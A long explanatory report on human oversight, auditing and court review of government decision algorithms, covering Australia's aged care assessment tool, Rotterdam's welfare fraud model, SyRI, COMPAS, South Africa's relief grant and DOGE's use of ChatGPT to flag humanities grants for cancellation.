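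A reviewer needs the legal authority to change the result and enough time to examine each case. An official who has to clear 90 files in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has five minutes for each. The reviewer also needs information from outside the software, because a caseworker who sees only a risk score has nothing to compare it with. Her training should cover the mistakes this particular system tends to make. Disagreeing with the system must not be harder for her than agreeing. In Telangana, officials had to supply reasons and evidence to overrule Samagra Vedika, but not to accept its results.

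A useful first check is to count how often reviewers overturn the software's results. If they overturn almost none, the software may be excellent, or the reviewers may be approving results without checking them. The agency can find out which by adding some files with known mistakes, without telling the reviewers, and counting how many they correct.

### What the law asks for

The EU's AI Act treats oversight largely as a matter of design. Under Article 14, suppliers must build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Together, the two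 articles cover most of what a reviewer needs, but neither mentions time or protects a reviewer whose manager thinks she disagrees too often. Both, like most of the Act's high-risk rules, are still postponed.

Under Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act loosened the general restriction on such decisions but kept tighter rules for those that use sensitive data such as health records. A person affected by a significant solely automated decision can demand information about it, give their side, get a human to intervene and contest the result. These rights therefore depend on how "meaningful" is defined, and ministers can define it further by regulation. An agency has fewer duties if its staff are meaningfully involved, which gives it a reason to describe a quick glance as meaningful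 involvement.

The Dutch case over Uber drivers' accounts showed that a company may have to prove its staff did more than glance at a decision. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million over automated decisions. The fine is under appeal, so it does not yet settle how much human involvement is enough, but it does change the economics of human review. If a proper review costs €20 in staff time, €825 million would pay for about 41 million reviews.

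### Australia's aged care tool

In Australia's Support at Home programme, the law stops trained staff from changing an algorithm's result even when they think it is wrong. The programme, which began on 1 November 2025, helps older people keep living in their own homes. An assessor interviews the applicant and enters the answers into the Integrated Assessment Tool, using any of 11 established clinical tests that seem relevant. The algorithm then sets the level of funding.

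Internal papers in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) describe three layers in the algorithm's calculation. The first assesses what the person can and cannot do. The second assesses how well her existing help meets her needs. The last uses regression equations to adjust for "compounding factors", which make life more complicated for her than for somebody with similar abilities and help.

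She may get no ongoing home support, a place in a more basic programme, or one of eight Support at Home levels. According to the Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*, the levels run from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year, and an error of one level can change the amount by A$5,300 to A$20,000. A second algorithm decides how urgent her case is, and so how long she waits.

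Ideally, the designers would have recorded what services people with different needs received and which of those people did well. The Hindustan Times article found no public evidence that anyone had done this. Instead, experts used the assessment answers to estimate how much support a person would need. Experts disagree about such estimates, and each of the 11 clinical tests has its own error rate.

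In October 2025 a department official wrote in an email that the algorithm was "not a black box model" and that independent experts could examine it. The official also wrote that the legal rules set out the first two layers but not the equations for the third. A welfare lawyer who had read every rule therefore still could not have calculated a client's level. The equations were secret, but nothing suggests that they were impossible to understand.

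### Why assessors cannot change the result

Guidance from May 2025 said that assessors could accept or adjust the tool's result, as HelloCare (2025) reported, and the software had buttons for doing so. But officials later told a Senate inquiry that the decision to remove this power was made in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. If so, the department told assessors they could override the tool about a year after deciding to remove that power.

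The prohibition exists because the officials who formally approve care must set the level using criteria in the Aged Care Rules 2025. Those criteria describe the tool's own calculation, so the department considers any other level unlawful. On 31 October, the day before the programme began, the department told the organisations that employ assessors about the change. Assessors could no longer move somebody from level 3 to level 4, though they could still override the tool to recommend short-term help, such as end-of-life care, or a place in a care home.

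The override button stayed in the software, but an assessor who uses it has to type in a reason. The department said it would monitor overrides and raise improper ones with the assessor's organisation as part of managing its contract, though it promised to be "supportive and educational" at first. But these organisations share A$1.5 billion in five-year contracts, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System*, and few would want a reputation for disagreeing with the software.

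The department's reason for this is consistency. Two people with the same needs should get the same money, and if assessors can change the result, the person with the more sympathetic assessor will do better. That is a serious argument when money is short. At the end of June 2026, more than 106,000 people were waiting for the level of help the government had approved for them, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. Giving one of them a higher level might make someone else wait longer. But one member of parliament pointed out that the government had underspent by A$1.4 billion in the last financial year, which the minister put down to providers' limited capacity.

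The department also told assessors that the algorithm rests on more than 22,000 assessments from a trial in 2023. Taylor Fry, the firm the department hired to review the trial data, was much more cautious about what the data could support. Its opinion was mainly about a classification system that would run alongside funding decisions. The firm said that judging whether the system would work well enough to remove the human decision-maker was outside its scope. It thought it prudent to run such a system for a while before letting it affect anyone's funding. It also found that assessors had used the depression scale in under 3 per cent of the trial's assessments, or fewer than 660 cases, probably because few people met the criteria for it. This leaves little evidence about those who did.

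### Reviews and the Ombudsman's investigation

People who think their level is wrong can ask the department to reconsider within 28 days. Liao, in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway, but not full human override*, reports 989 requests since November 2025, compared with 170 in the whole previous financial year. By early June, the department had finalised 606 of them. It upheld 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132. People withdrew 215 requests, and 102 had no legal standing.

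Those four figures add up to 541, which leaves 65 cases unaccounted for. The department changed the decision in 59 per cent of the 224 cases in which it upheld or changed it. Even if it upheld the decision in all 65 unaccounted-for cases, it would have changed 46 per cent.

That is not the tool's error rate, because people with strong grounds are more likely to ask for a review and persist with it. A changed decision also doesn't prove that the algorithm was at fault. A reviewer inside the department presumably has to apply the same rules, in which case she can raise somebody's level only by finding that an answer was wrong. Assessors are in a similar position. Liao explains that they can change the tool's inputs but not its output, which tempts a conscientious assessor to adjust the answers until the level looks right. Colorado's benefits workers did this when they entered fictitious data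 to get round faulty rules.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, announced an investigation in April 2026 and published the results on 26 October. He found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. Officials had argued for a locked algorithm to ensure consistency, but Anderson thought a reasonable person would "lack confidence that the system is in fact fair and consistent". The department "did not, and may still not" understand key parts of the legal framework it had created, according to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*.

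The human part of the system was weak too. UA.News reports that the department had not enforced the quality checks in its contracts or verified that all assessors held the required clinical qualifications. According to SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* (2026), it also made too little use of complaints to find faults. One family complained that their mother, who had a progressive neurological disease, faced a wait of ten to eleven months. An algorithm that relies on her abilities on the day of the interview can easily miss how fast she is losing them.

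The department published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October, less than three weeks before the report came out. Anderson welcomed this but could not yet say whether outside experts could use it to reproduce a result. The department cited its 2023 trial and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 as evidence of testing. Anderson replied that the department had run its trials and consultations on older versions of the tool, under laws that have since changed.

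Anderson did not try to establish whether the results made clinical sense or how many people got a wrong result, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). So nobody outside the department knows whether the typical assessor would do better than the tool. The argument against locking the result is that the tool will represent some people's conditions badly, and an assessor who sees this is forbidden to act on it.

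Anderson made ten recommendations. The main one is to change the law so that officials can substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. Others are for the department to explain the routes of appeal better and strengthen its audits.

The department merely "noted" the main recommendation. In June, the government had already created a priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease, which destroys the nerves that control movement, after the tool repeatedly underrated the urgency of their cases. In July it announced that assessors could refer doubtful results in complex cases to the department, but Anderson doubted this would be enough. A review route for exceptional circumstances is expected to open in January 2027, and the government has promised an independent review of both algorithms in the first half of that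 year.

Anne Ruston, the opposition's spokeswoman on aged care, introduced a bill that would let qualified assessors vary the algorithm's result. The bill would also require decision notices to explain how the tool was used, and would give people assessed since the programme began a right to reassessment. The petition *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide* says that the Senate has passed the bill and that the government is blocking it in the lower house. In November a Senate committee also recommended changing the law to let clinicians override the result at the point of assessment.

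Assessments could stay consistent even with limited overrides. The software already prompts assessors for a reason whenever they disagree, so the department could allow overrides on clinical grounds, have a second clinician check a sample, and look for patterns. If assessors across the country kept raising the level for people with the same disease, the department would learn where its equations were wrong. It learned that they were wrong for motor neurone disease only after patients had suffered from the errors.

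### Software that left out the human

In aged care, the software had an override, which the law removed. For Australian job seekers, Parliament created a role for human judgement, but the software continued to operate without it.

Since 2018 the Targeted Compliance Framework has suspended, cut or cancelled benefits when people persistently miss appointments or fail to apply for jobs. A 2022 amendment required a human decision-maker to consider a person's circumstances first, but its software was not updated to reflect the change, according to AAP's *Welfare recipient payments were unlawfully cancelled*. The subtitle of the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes the fault as "when the law is changed but the system isn't".

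The number of people affected was 964. IDM put it at 9,642, which is probably 964 with a footnote number run into it. Another 45 people lost payments through automated decisions under a different section of the law, bringing the total to the 1,009 reported in Information Age's *Not lawful govt system cancelled 1,009 job seekers benefits*.

The employment department stopped the main group of cancellations in July 2024, but its staff did not brief the Ombudsman's office about them until late November. The department then began reviewing each case and paying compensation. The Ombudsman recommended yearly training in administrative law for staff, and better consultation whenever a change in the law affects an automated system. Training only helps if there is a human reviewer, and in these cases nobody was there to notice, for example, that a man had missed his appointment because he was in hospital.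 A lawyer comparing the new section of the law with the old software would have helped more.

The government's 2026 disability insurance bill would reduce the human role in law as well. It would let computers make decisions that require evaluative judgement, in a scheme that pays only for support that is "reasonable and necessary". Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* describes the scheme's move towards software that generates a person's budget after an assessment of their needs. The aged care tool works similarly.

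Software can check an applicant's age without making a judgement. Whether a second wheelchair is reasonable for her depends on where she lives, who helps her and what she wants to do, and a program can answer that only by applying weights that officials have chosen. Officials therefore make the judgement once, for everybody, before they have heard of her, which makes it more important that a later reviewer can reach a different decision.

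### Green's objection to oversight rules

Restoring the human would not satisfy Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The policies rely on people to notice when an algorithm is wrong and to correct it.
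2. Experiments suggest that people are bad at this. They follow wrong advice, reject good advice, and cannot reliably tell how accurate an algorithm is.
3. So the promised protection mostly fails to appear.
4. The promise nevertheless makes it easier for agencies to adopt algorithms that they could not otherwise defend.
5. When something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame the official who was supposed to catch it.

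The fifth point describes much of what happened in aged care, even though assessors there had no power to oversee anything. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* reports that, after press coverage of inappropriate results, the department replied that the algorithm "relies on" what assessors put into it. That is true of any algorithm, so a wrong level can always be blamed on an assessor's answers, although assessors were not allowed to correct the result.

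Green would reverse the burden of proof by requiring an agency, before it uses an algorithm, to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then approve or reject the plan. Governments rarely ask for such evidence. Canada's directive, for example, requires a person to make the final decision for riskier systems, but a department does not have to show that this person catches mistakes.

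The weak step is the second one, because how well people oversee an algorithm depends on what they have to work with.

### How people treat a machine's advice

Busuioc and Saar Alon-Barkat tested in 2023 whether people defer to algorithms more than to other people. Participants in the Netherlands made a decision about teachers' jobs with the help of a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert. In experiments with 605 and 904 people, participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm's advice than the expert's. In the second experiment, they followed advice from either source more readily when it matched stereotypes about an ethnic minority. This pattern did not appear in a third experiment, which the researchers ran with 1,345 civil servants shortly after the childcare benefits scandal. The scandal may have made the civil servants more cautious.

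People can also be too quick to reject an algorithm. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2015) let some participants watch a statistical model make forecasts before choosing whether to bet on the model or on a human. These participants were less likely than the others to choose the model, even when they had seen it beat the human. They seem to have forgiven the human's mistakes more easily.

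Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors difficult cases to diagnose and let half of them use GPT-4, a language model. Those with the model scored 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent, which is no real difference. The model alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who had it missed most of the benefit it could have given them.

Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six cases each, with advice from ChatGPT. All the doctors had already taken a course of about 20 hours on using AI. For half of them, the study planted mistakes in the advice on three of the six cases. Those doctors scored about 73 per cent, compared with about 85 per cent for the rest, so general training in AI had not protected them from the mistakes.

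Diagnosing written cases is unlike deciding a benefit claim, and newer models make different mistakes. But a larger body of evidence supports the same conclusion. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to help when the people were better than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better.

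The most encouraging evidence comes from a working child welfare office in Allegheny County, where a technical fault made a tool show some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) compared staff decisions with the scores the tool should have shown. Staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They did not know about the fault, but they could notice when a score seemed wrong because they had the details of the report about the child and access to other records, whereas participants in an experiment usually see only what the researchers show them.

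Staff with their own information and the power to act on it did catch some errors, which is a reason to doubt Green's claim in its broadest form. This also suggests that an agency should worry when it replaces information its staff used to gather themselves.

### When checking adds errors

Even a reviewer who catches mistakes can do more harm than good overall. Suppose a system gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong. Reviewers correct 30 of those errors, but they also wrongly reverse 5 per cent of the 900 correct results, which is 45. The number of errors rises to

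$$100 - 30 + (0.05 \times 900) = 115$$

To reduce the total at that rate of wrong reversals, reviewers would have to correct more than 45 of the 100 errors. The result also depends on how good the software was. The same reviewers, who catch 30 per cent of errors and spoil 5 per cent of correct results, would have these effects on three systems:

| Errors in 1,000 cases before review | Errors corrected | Correct results reversed | Errors after review |
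|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 60 | 40 | 180 |
| 100 | 30 | 45 | 115 |
| 20 | 6 | 49 | 63 |

With the most accurate system, reviewers would make things worse even if they corrected every one of its 20 errors.

This would be the best argument for locking the aged care tool if anybody had measured the two rates. It is a stronger argument against making somebody second-guess every result than against letting people overturn a few. Suppose the reviewers of the 100-error system look only at 100 cases that claimants contest, 60 of which are wrong. If they correct 30 of those and wrongly reverse two of the other 40 (5 per cent), the total falls to 72 errors. Claimants have information about their own lives that the software lacks, so their objections are an easy way to find the cases worth a reviewer's time, though this works only for people who know they can object.

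Counting errors also treats them all as equal. Somebody wrongly refused a benefit may lose her home, while a wrong payment costs the agency some money. If all 30 corrections restored a benefit and all 45 wrong reversals granted one, many people would prefer the 115 errors to the original 100. An agency should therefore count the two kinds separately and say openly how many wrong payments it will accept to prevent one wrong refusal.

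### Asylum interviews in summary

A reviewer with the authority and time to disagree may still lack the information she needs to do so, because software has selected what she reads. Britain's Home Office piloted a language model that summarises asylum interviews for the officials who decide the claims. The officials still make the decisions, so formally they remain fully in charge.

In the Home Office's evaluation, published in 2025, 9 per cent of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the interview transcript, and the department removed those summaries from the pilot. The tool saved officials an average of 23 minutes a case. Fewer than half of the users who answered a survey said it gave them the correct information.

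Saving 23 minutes on each of 100 cases would free about 38 hours, but at the pilot's rate, nine of the summaries would be faulty. Officials can quickly spot a missing reference, but to find an inaccurate sentence they have to compare the summary with the transcript, and they don't know beforehand which summaries need checking. If that takes 23 minutes a case, it cancels out the time saved. The Home Office could filter out the faulty summaries during a pilot because people were looking for them. In ordinary use, the official who relies on a summary to save time must also notice its errors.

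The mistakes could lead an official to refuse an asylum claim because the applicant's story seems inconsistent. Suppose a woman says that soldiers came to her house in March, and later explains that they came again in May. A summary that gives both dates but omits her explanation makes her account seem contradictory. An official could read that summary carefully, reason sensibly from it, and still refuse her. The decision may look well argued to a supervisor who reads the same summary.

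Allegheny's staff could catch wrong scores because they had other information about the family. The asylum official can likewise check the summary against the interview transcript, but the tool saves time only if she reads less of the transcript. As a compromise, the Home Office could let her use the summary to find relevant passages, but forbid her from refusing a claim on any point she has not read in the applicant's own words. It could also have a second official decide a sample of claims from the full transcript, without seeing the summary, and count how often the two officials disagree.

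## Independent audit, complaints and court review

A caseworker who reviews a decision sees one file at a time and works for the agency that made it. People outside the agency can examine thousands of decisions together, and some of them can force the agency to change. An audit is a structured check of a system by people who neither built it nor run it. How much auditors can establish depends largely on the access the agency gives them.

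### What auditors can learn at each level of access

An auditor who has only a system's results can compare how often it flags people in different groups. If she can also submit invented cases, she can change one detail, such as a name, and see whether the result changes. But she can't tell how many flags were wrong without checking the facts another way, as officials in Telangana did by visiting people's homes.

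An auditor who has the agency's data and test results can calculate the system's error rates. For example, if the system wrongly flags 640 of 10,000 correct claims, its error rate for correct claims is 6.4 per cent. The auditor should examine these rates separately for each group.

| | Correct claims | Wrongly flagged | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 8,000 | 400 | 5% |
| Group B | 2,000 | 240 | 12% |
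| Everyone | 10,000 | 640 | 6.4% |

An honest claimant in Group B is more than twice as likely to face a false accusation. The total hides this because four-fifths of the claims come from Group A:

$$0.8 \times 5\% + 0.2 \times 12\% = 6.4\%$$

If Group B's rate rose to 15 per cent, the total would rise only to 7 per cent.

The agency might reply with another figure that is equally accurate. If the system also correctly flags 600 faulty claims in Group A and 360 in Group B, it has flagged 1,000 claims in Group A, 400 of them wrongly, and 600 in Group B, 240 wrongly. In both groups 40 per cent of flags are wrong, so a caseworker can rely on a flag equally in either group. The argument over COMPAS was similar. ProPublica found that the tool wrongly labelled black defendants high-risk almost twice as often as white ones, and its developer replied that a given score predicted reoffending about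 equally well for both. An imperfect system generally can't meet both standards when the groups differ in how often the predicted outcome happens. An auditor can report both figures, but someone with political responsibility has to choose between the standards.

Small samples can also mislead. If the auditor checked only 100 honest claimants from each group, chance alone could easily produce anywhere from 1 to 9 wrong flags in Group A and from 6 to 18 in Group B. She might see no difference between the groups, or a much larger one than exists.

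She also has to ask how the agency knows which claims were correct. Most agencies know this only about people they have investigated. If an agency investigates only the people the system flags, nobody learns how many faulty claims the system misses. The agency needs to check some claims at random to find out.

An auditor with full access to a model can run any test on it, such as changing one fact about every person in the data to see how the scores change. She can also see every input, so a forbidden input is hard to hide. But she can't learn from the model what staff did with the scores or whether the law allowed them to use the model.

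### Testing Rotterdam's welfare fraud model

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a machine-learning model, which the consultancy Accenture helped build, to choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. The model gave each person a score between 0 and 1 based on 315 pieces of information, including age, gender, neighbourhood, language skills and caseworkers' comments on their appearance. The city investigated about 1,000 of the highest scorers in an average year. Some only had to send in documents, but investigators visited others at home and reportedly went through their laundry and counted their toothbrushes.

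The newsroom Lighthouse Reports (2023) made more than 100 freedom of information requests in a dozen countries to obtain a system like this. Rotterdam was the only one of dozens of cities to hand over the model, and the process took almost two years. The city refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and sent charts instead. The code behind the charts turned out to contain the data, without names or postcodes. Feathers (2023), in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, notes that most municipalities are much less forthcoming.

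The model combines 500 decision trees, each with up to nine questions. Nobody could read them all and explain in a sentence why a person scored 0.6, but anyone with the file can run cases through it. *Suspicion Machines Methodology* (Braun, Constantaras and colleagues) describes two tests, both treating the top tenth of scores as high-risk.

The simpler test compared the scores of real groups, such as parents and everyone else. This shows who gets high scores but not why, because parents may differ from other people in many ways. For the second test, the journalists made two copies of the data that differed in only one fact. For example, everybody in the first copy was a man and everybody in the second was a woman. Any difference in the scores then had to come from gender.

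Parents were about 1.7 times as common among the high scorers as in the data overall. But when the journalists changed the data so that everyone had one child, the number of high scorers was only 1.09 times the usual number. Most of the gap therefore came from other facts that tend to go with having children, such as having been in a relationship.

When only language skill changed, the model was about 2.2 times as likely to flag people with poor Dutch as people with good Dutch. It was 1.25 times as likely to flag women as men. The journalists also changed several facts together and found that the model was more than five times as likely to flag a migrant mother as a single Dutch man.

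One possible reason to distrust the scores was that the training data included only 52 people under 27, while a representative sample of the same size would have included about 880. Age affected the scores more than any other fact, and young people scored highest.

The city estimated that the model was 50 per cent better at finding fraud than random selection. In a random sample, the city had found some breach of the rules in about 21 per cent of cases. If the two figures can be combined, investigators would find breaches by about 32 of every 100 people the model picked, and would investigate the other 68 needlessly. One expert reviewer called the model's performance "essentially random guessing". That is a little harsh given these figures, but 315 facts about each person is a lot of data to use for 11 extra cases in 100.

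The journalists had the model, which is the hardest thing to get, but the city would not tell them which people had actually broken the rules. Without that information, they could not calculate error rates like the 5 and 12 per cent in the earlier example. They could show that the model treated poor Dutch as a warning sign, but not whether it was wrong more often about people with poor Dutch. The legal question depends less on these error rates, because the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights regards choosing high-risk people by language as indirect discrimination.

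Rotterdam's programmers had written a test for bias much like the journalists' simpler one, but the city told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run the test. The city did find bias through other internal checks, and changed the model's inputs four times before suspending the model in 2021. That year, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund, government-backed auditors found that residents could not tell whether the model had flagged them. The city accepted the journalists' findings but would not share details of the replacement model it was designing.

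### Audit offices, ombudsmen, data regulators and courts

Rotterdam could have refused the journalists without consequence. Official bodies have more power, though the details vary by country.

| Body | What it can demand | What it can order | What a person may get |
|---|---|---|---|
| National audit office | Files, data and often software, from most of government | Usually nothing, but it reports to parliament | Nothing directly |
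| Ombudsman | An agency's documents and answers from its staff | Usually nothing, but it recommends | A corrected decision, an apology or money, if the agency agrees |
| Data protection authority | Personal data and an account of how the agency uses it | An end to unlawful use, and often a fine | Control over her data, but usually no compensation |
| Court | Whatever evidence bears on the case | An end to the practice, a new decision, sometimes compensation | Whatever the judge orders |

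An audit office is best placed to look for faults that nobody has complained about. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms that government bodies were using and found that six failed basic requirements. An audit office can compare agencies this way because it chooses its own subjects, but a person with an urgent problem can't make it take up her case.

Complaining to an ombudsman is free and doesn't require a lawyer. An ombudsman may settle a single complaint in weeks. A full investigation takes longer, though Australia's ombudsman finished investigating the aged care tool about six months after announcing the investigation. An agency can decline to follow an ombudsman's recommendations, as the Australian department did with the main one. A complaint does not usually extend the claimant's deadline for going to court.

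Data protection authorities can give orders, but they often act late. The Dutch regulator ruled against the childcare benefit model in 2020, about seven years after the tax authority began using it, and fined the tax authority €2.75 million in December 2021. The fine was a public finding of fault, but the money went from one part of the Dutch state to another, and parents got compensation through separate schemes.

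Courts have the strongest powers but usually take the longest. They also need someone who has been harmed, knows it, and can find a lawyer. Whether a judge then acts against a hidden method depends on which legal rule the secrecy breaks.

### Houston, Arkansas and Idaho

Houston's school district scored its teachers by how much their pupils' test results improved compared with what a statistical model predicted. The company SAS calculated the scores and treated its method as a trade secret. The district used low scores as grounds for dismissal and did not check the calculations. When the teachers' union sued in 2014, its expert got limited access to the method under a confidentiality order but could not reproduce a teacher's score.

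In 2017 a federal judge, Stephen Smith, ruled that the teachers' due process claim could go to trial. A teacher has a right to due process before losing her job, and if she cannot check her score, she cannot show that a typing error or a software fault produced it. Smith thought that if a secret method was incompatible with due process, the remedy was for the district to stop basing dismissals on it, and he did not order SAS to reveal its secrets. The district settled later that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they couldn't verify. The teachers lost their other main argument, that the scores were too irrational to use at all, so a public body might have won with a poor formula if it had let teachers check their scores.

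In 2016 Arkansas cut the home care of Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, from eight hours a day to five. She told the news service Context that the only explanation she got was that a nurse's computer had made the decision. She described months of missed baths and bad food. About 4,000 others had similar problems.

A federal judge ruled in 2016 that the state had breached due process because its notices did not explain the cuts well enough for people to contest them. A state judge stopped the formula in 2018 because officials had adopted it without properly notifying the public. No court had to decide whether the formula was fair. The lawsuits also revealed that the software handled cerebral palsy wrongly, which reduced the hours of hundreds of people, and that a version of it ignored problems caused by diabetes.

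Idaho's Medicaid program used a formula to set yearly care budgets for about 4,000 adults with developmental disabilities. When some of their budgets fell, the state refused to show them the formula, calling it a trade secret. They sued in 2012, and a federal court ordered the state to disclose it. Their lawyers then learned that the state had thrown away about two-thirds of the records meant for building the formula because those records had gaps and errors. In 2016 Judge Lynn Winmill ruled that the budget system violated due process. The state settled and agreed to develop a new one.

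Idaho is the clearest of the three cases because experts needed only the formula to find out what was wrong. In Houston, even an expert with partial access could not check the scores, so the teachers needed a rule about who should bear the harm when nobody can check a score.

### Loomis and SyRI

Eric Loomis was sentenced in Wisconsin with the help of a COMPAS score. The state's Supreme Court rejected his due process claim in 2016, partly because he could check the information that went into the score. Some of it came from his own answers and the rest from public records. The trial judge had also said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS.

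Checking the inputs did not help Loomis, who wanted to challenge how the company combined them and whether it should have used his gender. The court required warnings to judges that the company kept its weights secret, that the score described groups of offenders, that some studies had raised the question of whether the tool rated minority defendants too harshly, and that nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population. A judge who reads these warnings knows that the score may be wrong, but not by how much or in which direction for the person in court.

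A Dutch court treated secrecy differently four years later. The SyRI system combined government records, including those on work, tax, benefits, debts and housing, to identify people who might be committing fraud. Officials used it in poorer neighbourhoods. The state did not tell people it had flagged them, and it kept the risk factors secret so that fraudsters could not adapt. Civil rights groups and a trade union sued in 2018.

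The European Convention on Human Rights allows a state to intrude on private life only if it can show that the intrusion is necessary and proportionate. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague accepted that fighting fraud was a good enough reason for collecting data. But the judges could not check how SyRI, the government's fraud-detection system, worked, or even establish whether it learned from data or followed fixed rules, so they could not tell whether it discriminated against poor people and migrants. They therefore ruled that the law behind SyRI did not contain enough safeguards to justify the intrusion. The government did not appeal.

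Neither court saw the full method. In Wisconsin, Loomis had to prove that the secrecy had harmed him, while in The Hague the state had to justify its use of SyRI. Both lost, largely because they couldn't prove their case. The Dutch approach makes more sense when the government is keeping the secret, since it can solve the problem by disclosing more, if necessary to the judges alone. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* now offers a way to do that. The Hague ruling does not make every secret system unlawful, because the court considered SyRI's secrecy in light of the unusually wide range of data it used.

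### South Africa's relief grant

South Africa introduced its Social Relief of Distress grant in 2020, during the pandemic, and now pays R370 (about US$23) a month to about 8.5 million people. New rules in 2022 required people to apply online. Software checks applicants' bank accounts and government databases every month, and refuses anyone whose income seems to exceed R624.

The checks are simple but often wrong. The legal scholar Gaffley explains that the software could count any deposit as income, even a loan or money held for a relative. The databases were also out of date and could list unemployed people as having jobs. People the software refused could appeal only online. The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022, partly because the government also applied a very low income limit.

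In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria ruled that the online-only rule and the automated checks were unconstitutional. Judge Leonard Twala went further than most judges do in such cases by concluding that the obstacles were meant to exclude people. Daily Maverick's *SRD grant system design has ‘ulterior purpose’ to exclude people* (2026) quotes his finding that officials had stayed within budget "by reducing the uptake of deserving and qualifying people". He also ordered the government to accept applications in person, stop counting gifts and one-off payments as income, and raise the grant over time.

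The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. Damons (2026), in *South Africa*, reports that the lawyer for the social security agency said a return to human processing would cause "administrative paralysis", with about 15 million people on the system. He admitted that outdated databases could wrongly exclude people, but said those people could appeal and have their information corrected. The Treasury's lawyer put the cost of the changes at up to R139 billion a year and argued that judges should not direct public spending. One judge asked why agency offices could not help people too poor to own a phone.

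The groups that brought the case cast doubt on the argument about appeals. According to *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026), they said that the database checks had an error rate of 33 per cent and that the government rejected 99 per cent of appeals. If a third of refusals were wrong and 300 typical applicants appealed, about 100 should win, but at that rejection rate only three would. Both figures come from one side in a lawsuit, and people who appeal may not be typical, but they would have to be very unusual to explain such a gap.

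The judges reserved their decision, and no ruling had been reported by early December 2026. Applications were still online-only at the time of the hearing, 19 months after Twala's judgment.

### Grants cancelled with ChatGPT

In April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, that the National Endowment for the Humanities had awarded to scholars, museums and archives. In its letters to recipients, the government wrote that their work no longer served the agency's needs and priorities, but did not disclose that ChatGPT had supplied many of the reasons for the cancellations.

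In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, McMahon (2026) describes how two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), President Trump's cost-cutting team, arrived at the agency in March 2025. Neither had worked in government or managed grants before. Trump had ordered agencies to stop funding diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and the agency's staff had already rated its grants for any connection to DEI. One of the DOGE employees, Justin Fox, wanted to find more grants to cancel among those that staff had marked as unrelated.

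Fox gave ChatGPT the short description of each grant and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with yes or no and be under 120 characters. He did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither he nor his colleague, Nate Cavanaugh, read the grant applications.

ChatGPT answered yes for a whaling museum that wanted an "inclusive" exhibition, the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, and an edition of ancient Roman laws. It also answered yes for a history of the plastics industry's influence on building codes. Its explanation for that answer only described the project and added "#DEI". Fox copied the answers into the spreadsheets that DOGE used to choose which grants to cancel. It cancelled 1,057 grants as related to DEI.

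The agency's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, did not know that Fox had used ChatGPT, but he noticed that some of the reasons made no sense and asked DOGE to spare those grants. Fox and Cavanaugh refused. DOGE then sent the letters from an address outside the agency, with McDonald's name typed at the bottom.

When recipients sued, the government had to give the court the record of its decision. It produced 27 documents, which did not explain how anyone had chosen the grants and contained no evidence that AI had been used. In December 2025 Judge Colleen McMahon ordered a proper search. The government found about 3,700 more documents, and the officials had to testify. The prompt and ChatGPT's answers came out only after this search and testimony.

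The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any sorting of grants by viewpoint. Judge McMahon rejected this in May 2026, calling ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had picked the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. Fox called the answers an intermediate step, but the government could not name any grant he had kept after disagreeing with ChatGPT. McMahon compared the argument to a lawyer blaming software for a brief full of invented cases.

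The judge ruled that the cancellations violated the First Amendment by punishing people for the views in their work, and that they discriminated by race, sex and other protected characteristics. She also ruled that DOGE had no legal power over the grants. It made no difference whether ChatGPT had classified a grant correctly, because DOGE cancelled it based on the label either way.

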